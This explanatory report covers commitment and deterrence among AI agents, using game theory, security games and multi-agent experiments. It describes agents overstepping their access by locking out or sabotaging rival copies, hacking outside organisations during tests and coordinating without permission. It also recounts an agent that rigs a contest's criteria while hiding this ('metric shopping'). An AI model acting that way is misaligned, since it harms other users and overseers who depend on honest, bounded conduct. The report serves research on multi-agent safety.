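# Commitment and deterrence of attacks among cooperating AI agents

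## What are commitment and deterrence, and why do AI agents need them?

Commitment and deterrence are ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A commitment binds a party in advance to a course of action it might later prefer to drop. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by influencing what the attacker expects to result from it. Economists and strategists developed both ideas for people, firms and states, most intensively during the Cold War, when they asked how a government could make a threat of nuclear retaliation believable if carrying it out would ruin the government itself.

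The same ideas apply to software that acts on its own. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Different people and organisations run these agents, which increasingly interact in the same codebases, markets and networks. In this report, an attack is an action that harms another agent and from which the attacker gains or expects to gain, such as deleting a rival's work or taking delivery of something and then refusing to pay.

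AI agents can attack one another without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The instances did not know about each other at first, and they quickly took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, one of the more capable models tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce, some only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

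Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that AI agents being tested can attack people and organisations that have no part in the test. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In both cases the agents also coordinated with one another without permission, as Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The testers had switched off some safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary use.

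### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. It need not be money; for a software agent, it could measure how well the outcome serves the agent's instructions. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation the game could produce, including situations that never arise. Deterrence relies on plans for such situations, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

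The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each run an agent on a shared server. Each agent can keep to its agreed share of computing time (cooperate) or seize some of the other's (defect). In each cell below, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

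If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because switching to defection alone raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as it is here, where both get 1 but would each get 3 if they both cooperated.

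The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which all players do better if all cooperate, yet each may have reason to defect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a test for two-player games. R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating against a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of T − R (which Clifton labels greed) and P − S (fear) is positive. The payoffs above pass, with 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 5. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would give them an average of 2.5.

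Greed is 2 in this game and fear is 1, so an agent has two reasons to defect. Reassurance addresses only fear, because an agent that is certain its counterpart will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

### An empty threat

In many attacks, one side moves first and the other responds, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at once. For example, an attacker decides whether to attack a defender. If it does, the defender decides whether to absorb the loss or retaliate.

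| Course of play | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker attacks, defender absorbs | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker attacks, defender retaliates | −1 | −1 |

The defender would like to announce that it will retaliate. An attacker who believed this would leave, because it would get −1 from attacking and 0 from leaving. The strategies "leave" and "retaliate if attacked" even form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would lose by switching to an attack, and the defender gains nothing by changing a plan it never has to use.

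Working through the game from the end, a method called backward induction, shows the problem. Once an attack has happened, the defender gets 0 for absorbing the loss and −1 for retaliating, so it absorbs the loss. The attacker can foresee this, so it expects 2 for attacking and 0 for leaving, and it attacks. The defender's threat was empty because carrying it out would only have made the defender worse off.

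Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats, so in 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onward. "Leave, and retaliate if attacked" fails this test because, once attacked, the defender would rather not retaliate. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium here, the attacker attacks and the defender absorbs the attack.

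Suppose the defender can commit to retaliating before the attacker moves, for example by handing the response to an automatic program that nobody can stop. The defender can then no longer choose to absorb the loss, so the attacker gets −1 if it attacks and 0 if it leaves. The attacker therefore leaves. The defender receives 2 instead of 0, and it avoids the losses that retaliating would bring because it never has to retaliate. It gains by giving up an option, a paradox that the economist Thomas Schelling placed at the centre of the study of conflict.

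A commitment can leave an option available but make it less attractive. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish "hard" devices, which remove actions, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives for taking them. In the attack game, the defender could use a soft device by placing a deposit with a third party and forfeiting it if it ever let an attack pass. Any deposit above 1 is enough, because letting an attack pass would then leave the defender with less than the −1 it gets from retaliating.

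Either kind of device works only by changing what the attacker expects. A threat is credible when the other side has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. If the defender installs its automatic program in secret, the attacker still expects a payoff of 2, attacks, and triggers the retaliation. Both then get −1, which is worse for the defender than making no commitment.

### Threats and promises

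A threat attaches a harm to an action one wants to discourage, and a promise attaches a benefit to an action one wants to encourage. When the time comes to carry out either one, the agent that made it may prefer not to. The defender in the attack game would rather not retaliate, because retaliating would lower its own payoff, and an agent that has promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma would rather take 5 than 3. Dafoe and colleagues use the term "commitment problems" for the inability to make credible threats or promises. They stress that the players in the prisoner's dilemma already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication would not help.

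A can get B to cooperate by making a conditional commitment, which is one whose action depends on what others do or have committed to do. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, B cooperates. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not help A, because B would get 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, and A would be left with 0. Dafoe and colleagues observe that conditional commitments are harder to construct than unconditional ones, since they bind the agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. When both sides move at once, A's action has to depend on a choice that A has not yet seen. One solution is for each player to act through a program that can read the other player's program. Theorists study program equilibrium in this setting.

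Every deterrent threat also contains a promise. "If you attack, I will retaliate" implies "if you do not attack, I will leave you alone". An attacker that expects to suffer −1 whether or not it attacks has no reason to refrain, so a defender known for striking first weakens its own deterrent.

### Punishment, denial and prevention

The attack game treats retaliation as certain or absent. In practice it comes with some probability, and the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of what follows in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. If p is the chance of punishment, f the penalty and g the gain from the offence, then an offender who cares only about the average result holds back when

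p × f > g.

In the attack game, the gain is 2 and the penalty is 3, because retaliation takes the attacker from 2 down to −1. The threat therefore deters an attack when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.5, an attack is worth 0.5 on average, so the attacker goes ahead. At p = 0.8, it is worth −0.4, so the attacker does not attack.

An attack is punished only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent responsible, and then acts. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the one before it did, the overall chance of punishment is about 0.73, just enough to deter the attack in this example. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.51, which is too low to deter the attack. A larger penalty can in theory make up for a low p, but it also does more damage when the wrong agent is punished.

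Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker after an attack, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Let q be the chance that the attack succeeds, and suppose that the chance of punishment, p, is the same whether or not it does. The attacker then holds back when p × f > q × g. If the defender's precautions halve q, the chance of punishment needed to deter the attack also halves, from two thirds to one third.

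Denial can work alone only if the attacker loses something by trying. If each attempt loses the attacker 0.5, an attack with a gain of 2 is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success drops below a quarter. If the attacker loses nothing by trying, any chance above zero makes the attack worth trying repeatedly. This is a problem for anyone defending against software, which can repeat an attempt many times using very few resources.

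Prevention differs from both kinds of deterrence because it makes the harmful action impossible, whatever the attacker wants or expects. In a shared codebase, an agent without permission to alter another agent's files cannot delete them. By contrast, backups that restore deleted files within seconds are a form of denial, since deletion then achieves almost nothing, and suspending an agent that deletes files is punishment. A major advantage of prevention is that it also stops an attacker who is confused, reckless or badly informed. However, somebody must foresee the harmful action, and honest work often requires the same permission. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could lock one another out because they had administrator rights on the machine they shared. Narrower rights would have prevented that, but not every way of spoiling another agent's work.

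### How software agents differ from people and states

The theory makes few assumptions about the players, but its practical conclusions depend a good deal on who they are. Clifton expects advances in machine intelligence to change three abilities in particular: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modelling other agents.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use the term "open-source agent" for a program whose source code other programs can read. AI agents can, in principle, be open in this way. In the attack game, the attacker could inspect the defender's program and find the line that triggers retaliation, whereas a human defender can offer only words and a record of past conduct. Critch, Dennis and Russell caution that even a single game between fully specified open-source agents can have counterintuitive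 results.

People can change an agent's code, so inspecting it is useful only if the program the attacker read is the one that runs when the attack comes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that those who deploy agents may claim to run one kind while running another. The ability to change code also makes some new commitments possible. An AI system could bind itself to erase private information after using it, whereas people cannot forget at will.

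Copying AI agents can also help regulators deter them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine a trading strategy that is profitable but harms the market, and that regulators struggle to detect in live trading. A regulator could place copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and impose real fines for using it there. This works only if an agent cannot tell the simulation from the real exchange, in which case it may do better, on average, by avoiding the strategy in both. In Becker's terms, the regulator has raised p, the probability of punishment, without monitoring the real market any better.

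Copying also undermines penalties. People and firms refrain from misconduct partly because a bad reputation follows them. An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh one, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents that are this easy to create and destroy to earn little trust by default. Anthropic similarly notes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and that anyone running them can fork or repurpose them at will. If an agent loses nothing by being suspended, the penalty f is close to zero and the threat won't deter it, however likely detection is. The penalty has to fall on something that outlasts the agent, such as a deposit or the operator's reputation.

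AI agents also need commitments because fast-moving events can leave human overseers little time to respond. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies concluded the algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. If a response to an attack must arrive within seconds, someone has to choose the response beforehand, which is in effect a commitment. Any error in that choice will take effect just as fast.

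### Commitment as a topic in AI research

These questions belong to a field that Dafoe and colleagues named Cooperative AI. It uses artificial intelligence to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organise the field around four capabilities. Understanding covers other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities. Communication includes building a shared language and coping with deception. Commitment helps agents overcome the temptation to go back on a cooperative arrangement. Institutions provide norms and rules, from informal customs to legal systems. The four overlap. A threat deters only an agent that has heard and understood it, and an institution such as a court often makes a promise binding.

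Even if every agent is well designed and faithfully serves human goals, commitment and deterrence may still be necessary. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a variant of the traveler's dilemma, a game from economics. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus: 4 for choosing the lower quality, 2 if both choose the same, and 0 for choosing the higher.

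If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because the service loses one point and its bonus rises by two. The other agent then has reason to go lower still, and the same reasoning applies at every level. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. The bonus is set at 4 to keep the arithmetic simple. With a finer scale of qualities, the bonus can be arbitrarily small, so that each agent is almost perfectly aligned with what people want, and the only equilibrium is still the lowest quality. The example assumes that the agents play once, cannot bind themselves and always maximize their payoffs. Under these assumptions, good intentions in each agent do not guarantee a good result from several. Agents working for rival owners have goals that differ more than those of these two agents.

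The two researchers then survey solutions, starting with traditional ones such as repeating the game. Later ones seem far-fetched for humans but may suit software, such as cooperation between copies of a program or between programs that read each other's code.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together), and collusion (agents cooperate when people want them to compete). They identify difficulty with commitment and trust as one of seven factors behind these failures. In their definition, an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. They call the ability to do this credibly "dual-use" because it helps attackers as readily as defenders. Their example is ransomware,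 malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay a hacker who can credibly commit to restoring the data afterwards.

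## Why can committing in advance prevent an attack?

The defender in the attack game did better once it could no longer choose to absorb a loss. Schelling (1956) made the general argument in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writing that constraining an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". Having the option to give in can weaken a bargainer, because the other side knows the option is there.

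In his example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer says that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He would rather lose the house than pay more than $16,000, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

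### Schelling's devices

An agent that would want to fight back anyway doesn't need a commitment device and only has to tell others that it would. Schelling describes several devices for threats that would also hurt the agent making them, like the defender's threat in the attack game.

The most direct way to commit is to remove one's own choice. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident when the other party no longer could. A driver who visibly speeds up until he cannot stop leaves that last chance to the other driver, who has to yield to avoid a crash. Giving up a choice also protects against threats. Some trucks carried signs warning that the driver could not control the alarm and lock system, so a robber had nothing to gain by threatening the driver. Similarly, an attacker cannot coerce a software agent into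 releasing funds if the agent has no authority to release them.

A party can also commit by handing the decision to a delegate whose instructions nobody can change in time, or whose incentives differ from its own. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. In the 1960 book, Schelling adds that extortionists similarly employ thugs and sadists because victims believe such people will carry out a threat that their employer might shrink from. Anyone who deploys a software agent can delegate in both ways, by fixing its instructions and by giving it an objective that differs from their own.

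A party can also commit by staking its reputation. A union that bargains with many employers can say that conceding to one would weaken its position with all the others. This works only if the other employers can observe both the union's original demand and the final outcome. Staking a reputation can also work with a single counterpart if the two expect to deal with each other again.

None of these devices is completely reliable. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the buyer would then be free to pay more. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off would be too expensive. Two parties may also bind themselves to incompatible positions before either hears of the other's commitment, a danger discussed in a later section.

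### The chain-store paradox

An agent may need more than the prospect of future encounters to stake its reputation. In 1978, Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium, published an example that raises this doubt. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns.

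| What happens in a town | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights with low prices | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it accepts entry and gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by fighting. The last competitor foresees this and enters. Fighting in the 19th town therefore cannot keep the last competitor out, so the chain accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain earns 40.

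Suppose instead that the chain threatens to fight in the first 17 towns and the competitors believe it. The chain then earns 5 in each of those towns and 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91. If ten of the first 17 competitors enter anyway and the chain fights them all, it still earns 41. Backward induction rules out fighting even though it looks like the better policy. Any agent that relies on its reputation faces the same problem if its dealings will end at a known point.

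Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolve the paradox by making competitors slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. A "weak" chain would rather accept entry, as in Selten's example, while a "strong" one gains from fighting. In this version, a competitor gets 0 for staying out, b if it enters and the chain accepts, and b − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, with b between 0 and 1. Entering is therefore worth b minus the probability of a fight, so a competitor enters only if it thinks that probability is below b.

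A strong chain always fights. If a weak chain accepts entry even once, it reveals that it is weak, and all later competitors enter. While many towns remain, a weak chain therefore fights as well, and competitors who expect this stay out. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a competitor with n towns left, counting its own, stays out if the probability that the chain is strong exceeds b to the power n. Suppose b is 0.5 and competitors put the probability that the chain is strong at 1 in 1,000. Since 0.5 to the power 10 is 1/1,024, nobody enters until fewer than ten towns remain. If entry is more tempting, with b at 0.9, competitors start to enter sooner, once fewer than 66 towns remain.

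Near the end, a weak chain fights only some of the time. Suppose b is 0.5 and the initial probability that the chain is strong is 0.1. In the third town from the end, a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. The overall probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the competitor enters. If the chain fights, the probability that it is strong rises from 0.1 to 0.25, which leaves the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

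The chain also has to care enough about later towns. Suppose a weak chain loses 1 when it fights and earns a when a competitor stays out. Kreps and Wilson find that it gives in at the first challenge if its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one, is below 1/(a + 1), which is one quarter when a is 3. When each side is unsure of the other's type, both may fight to protect their reputations.

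A few agents with a built-in rule to retaliate could protect many others that would prefer not to retaliate, as long as attackers cannot tell them apart. If attackers could read the agents' code, this protection would end, because they would see which agents would not retaliate. Those agents would then have to actually commit to retaliating in order to deter attacks.

### Committing to a random strategy

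The standard model of open commitment is the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm gains if it can commit to a level of production before its rival chooses. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, observes it and chooses its own best response. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with set probabilities. The follower then knows the probabilities but not which action will come up.

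Suppose a defender decides whether to inspect incoming code before an attacker decides whether to hide something harmful in it. Inspecting loses the defender 1. If an attack goes undetected, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 4. If it is detected, it does no damage and the attacker loses 6. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays out |
|---|---|---|
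| **Defender inspects** | −1, −6 | −1, 0 |
| **Defender does not inspect** | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither side can commit. If the defender always inspected, the attacker would never attack, so the defender would do better not to inspect. If the defender never inspected, the attacker would always attack. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. The defender inspects 40% of the time, which makes the attacker indifferent because its expected gain from attacking uninspected (0.6 × 4) equals its expected loss from being inspected (0.4 × 6). The attacker attacks 10% of the time, which makes the defender indifferent because it loses 1 if it inspects and an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it doesn't.

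Now suppose the defender commits to inspecting 41% of the time, and the attacker can observe this commitment. An attack is worth 0.59 × 4 − 0.41 × 6 = −0.1 to the attacker, so it doesn't attack. The defender loses only what it spends on inspecting, an average of 0.41. It inspects almost as often as before but loses less than half as much, because the attacks stop. Without a commitment, the defender could not keep to this policy, since it would want to stop inspecting once the attacks ended. Randomising also matters, because a commitment to inspect every time would deter the attacker too, but the defender would lose 1, no less than it loses without a commitment.

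In 2006, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how hard it is to compute the best commitment, and gave an efficient method for two players with known payoffs. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response. Each search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The leader then picks the best of the results.

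In the inspection game, the attacker is willing to stay out if the defender inspects at least 40% of the time, and the defender then loses as little as 0.4. If the defender inspects at most 40% of the time, the attacker is willing to attack, and the defender's smallest loss is 6.4, with 0.4 from inspections and 6 from undetected attacks. The defender therefore chooses to keep the attacker out. The attacker is indifferent at exactly 40%, so the defender inspects slightly more often.

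Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best mixed commitment is NP-hard with three or more players, or when the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every such case. Defenders often face attackers of unknown type, so later researchers put much of their effort into algorithms that are fast enough in practice.

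### Security games in use

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender has too few guards, patrols or inspections to cover every target. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / −1 | 50% |
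| 2 | −4 / 2 | −1 / −2 | 33% |
| 3 | −4 / 4 | 0 / −3 | 50% |
| 4 | −5 / 10 | −2 / −10 | 67% |

If the defender covered every target half the time, the attacker would choose target 4, where it expects to gain 2.5 and the defender expects to lose 6. With the best coverage, the attacker expects to gain 0 at every target. By guarding target 1 very slightly less and the others slightly more, the defender can steer the attacker there and expect to lose only about 0.5. The attack still happens in this example, but at the target where it does the least harm.

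The first large application was ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and canine patrols. USC Viterbi, the engineering school whose researchers built it, described a blank schedule with a "randomize" button that fills in times and places. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* explains that staff could override the schedule, and that the software warned them if their changes seemed to make it less random. Repeatedly moving patrols to convenient hours undoes the commitment, even if each change looks minor.

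Other agencies followed. Sinha and colleagues list IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard uses to plan patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers, and TRUSTS schedules ticket checks on the Los Angeles metro. Audit games, in which a defender chooses both what to check and how heavily to punish violations, are closer to the problems of software agents. Researchers have applied them to privacy rules in US hospitals.

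It is harder to say how many attacks these systems prevented. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence of deterrence. PROTECT's developers instead compared its schedules with ones people had drawn up, and asked mock attackers to assess the patrols. Researchers could test deterrence more directly where offences are common, as with fare evasion in Los Angeles, and they ran extensive field evaluations of PAWS in Malaysia and Uganda. The long use of ARMOR and IRIS shows that agencies found the method practical, but not that it reduced attacks.

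### What if the attacker does not behave as the model assumes?

An attacker that doesn't observe the commitment may wrongly believe that the defender in the inspection game never inspects, and so attack every time. At an inspection rate of 41%, the defender then loses 0.41 + 0.59 × 10 = 6.31 on average. But the defender would have had no better rate to choose in the equilibrium without commitment, where it inspects 40% of the time. Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011 that in a broad class of security games, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker observes nothing. A defender that is unsure whether attackers are watching can therefore use this strategy, but it gets the full benefit only if attackers know about it.

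Some attackers see only part of the defender's pattern of inspections. *Trends and Applications in Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reviews methods for this "bounded surveillance". Suppose an attacker watches the defender for ten days and assumes that the inspection rate it observes is the true rate. If the defender inspects 41% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the attacker sees three inspections or fewer and concludes that attacking is worthwhile. If the defender inspects 60% of the time, that chance falls to about 5%. The defender loses 0.6 at the higher rate, which is still less than the 1 it loses without commitment. It could lose less by publishing its rate, if it can prove that it keeps to it.

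Attackers do not always choose what is best for them, so Sinha and colleagues describe models in which an attacker chooses each target with some probability. In one model, the probability of attacking target t is proportional to e raised to the power wc + a, where c is how often the defender covers the target, a is how attractive it is, and w is a negative number for how strongly coverage puts attackers off. Researchers estimate a and w from past attacks, which is practical for poaching but much less so for rare attacks. Kar, Fang and colleagues also found in *A Game of Thrones* that earlier models ignored how attackers adapt after their own successes and failures. Deterrence cannot work on an attacker that does not respond to coverage at all, so an inspection then helps only by catching the attack.

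The defender may also misjudge how much the attacker would gain. A rate of 41% deters attackers who would gain up to about 4.2 from an undetected attack, so one that would gain 5 still attacks. Raising the rate to 50% deters gains of up to 6, and 60% deters gains of up to 9. In this game, the defender can therefore protect itself against its own mistakes with a fairly small increase in the rate. For larger problems, Sinha and colleagues describe methods that choose the strategy with the best worst case over a range of possible payoffs. Other methods learn a rational attacker's preferences by trying different strategies and observing its responses. They need a manageable number of trials, but the defender must be able to withstand the attacks that happen during them.

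### Signalling a willingness to fight back

The inspection game assumes that the defender can commit to an action in advance. Often it cannot, but it may still be able to show how willing it is to respond. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that is either resolute, and fights if attacked, or irresolute, and backs down. Only the defender knows which it is. The paper compares two kinds of signal. "Burning money" means spending resources before any attack, as a state does when it holds a military exercise. "Burning bridges" means creating a penalty that applies only if the defender backs down after an attack, for example by making a public vow.

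In one numerical example, the disputed object is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender, and 40% of potential attackers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. If attackers mistook an irresolute defender for a resolute one, it would keep the object 40% of the time, for an expected value of 0.32. A resolute defender therefore has to burn resources worth 0.32 to prove itself, because an irresolute one would also burn any smaller amount.

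Sawada and colleagues then let the defender commit to a signalling rule before it learns how resolute it will be. The rule fixes which signal it sends in each case but leaves it free to fight or back down. An irresolute defender can no longer copy a resolute one's signal, so the two signals only have to differ, and the defender can use the smallest cost available (0.1 in the example). If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, the best rule is to send the costly signal only when it is irresolute. Doing nothing then becomes a sign of strength. With a 90% chance of being resolute, the average cost of signalling is 0.288 without commitment. It falls to 0.09 if the resolute defender bears the minimum cost and to 0.01 if the irresolute one does.

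Sawada and colleagues show that burning bridges gives the defender a higher payoff than burning money, even with a committed rule, when the penalty for backing down is large enough to stop an irresolute defender from bluffing. In the same example, a penalty of at least 0.53 is enough, and no defender ever incurs it. If the defender can create only small penalties, irresolute defenders bluff and attackers sometimes test them. The committed rule is then better for the defender, however likely the defender is to be resolute, and it also makes war less likely.

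Large penalties can make war more likely, because they may lock an irresolute defender into fighting. Suppose two thirds of attackers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight, and half of all defenders are resolute. With burning money, war breaks out only when a resolute defender meets an attacker that nothing deters, which happens one time in six. A penalty of 1.02 or more makes every defender fight if attacked, which doubles the chance of war to one in three. The defender still prefers the penalty because it deters more attackers, so its preference is a poor guide to what is best for both sides.

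A state could commit to a signalling rule by law, or by having an automated system assess the situation and carry out the costly action. The US military's DEFCON levels, which tie readiness measures to the level of threat, already have some of the necessary features. An agent's owner could publish a program that decides when the agent sends a costly signal. Sawada and colleagues leave open how well such a rule works if the defender can sometimes change it or intervene in the algorithm, as the airport police could with ARMOR.

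## Do AI agents understand the conflicts they are in?

The attacker in the inspection game knew what it could gain, what the defender could do and how often the defender inspected. An agent in a shared codebase or market has to work these things out for itself. It has to identify the players, who may include the people instructing the other agents, and learn what each one wants, knows and can do. It also has to know whether the players will meet again, because if they won't, restraint now brings no later benefit.

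### Mistaking a coordination problem for a hostile one

Suppose agents A and B both have administrator rights on a server. Each can wait or lock the other out. A's payoff comes first.

| | B waits | B locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A locks B out** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that an agent that strikes a peaceful counterpart gets 2 instead of 5. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, one where both wait and get 3 each, and one where both strike and get 1 each. Waiting together is better for both, but striking is safer because it guarantees at least 1.

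Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. Waiting is worth 3 × (1 − p) to A and striking is worth 2 − p, so A should wait if p is below one half. Suppose A wrongly believes that B would get 5 by striking first. A then expects B to strike whatever A does, so p is 1, and A strikes, expecting to get 1 instead of 0. B had intended to wait, so it gets 0 and A gets 2, which is less than the 3 A would have got by waiting. B now has good reason to think A is hostile. B might also strike first if it understands A's aims but thinks A has probably misjudged B's.

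In this game fear is 1 and greed is −1, by the measures introduced earlier. Reassurance is therefore enough to prevent an attack, and a threat could do harm by raising p. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, taking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, will wait even though its counterpart gains by striking, and will get 0.

### Three copies and one codebase

Something close to the first mistake occurred in an Anthropic experiment where three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite one program in different languages. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

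The agents' interests conflicted because only one version could end up in use. But each agent was only carrying out its instructions and did not set out to harm the others. Copies of every model tested mistook one another for saboteurs, when the situation was closer to the game economists call the battle of the sexes, in which each player prefers a different outcome but all prefer agreement to a fight.

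The agents may have found it harder to agree because they were identical. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers around 53,000 games, found that copies of a model coordinate well when their interests coincide. They do much worse when they have to take different roles, because they reason alike and tend to make the same choice.

Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, settled within two hours, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved.

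In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They apologised in notes to one another, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. This brought in the people the agents had left out, whose instructions had caused the conflict and who could change them.

Agents running Mythos 5 reached truces in 98% of episodes, but this figure overstates the model's restraint. Some truces came only after one agent had locked out its rivals and could choose whether to negotiate. The same happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

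Agents can also use their understanding of the other side to win. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded and gave up the tasks their users had set them, so two of the three users did not get what they asked for.

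Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends on whether a model considers how others will react and whether it stops to consult a human when instructions are ambiguous. The experiment did not vary either factor, so this remains a guess. It also tested only Claude models, each against copies of itself.

### A game of attacking or waiting

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game to find out what makes language models more likely to attack first. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best outcome is to attack an opponent who does nothing and the worst is to do nothing and be attacked. The agents saw only this ranking, without numbers, and did not know that the game would end after ten periods if nobody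 attacked.

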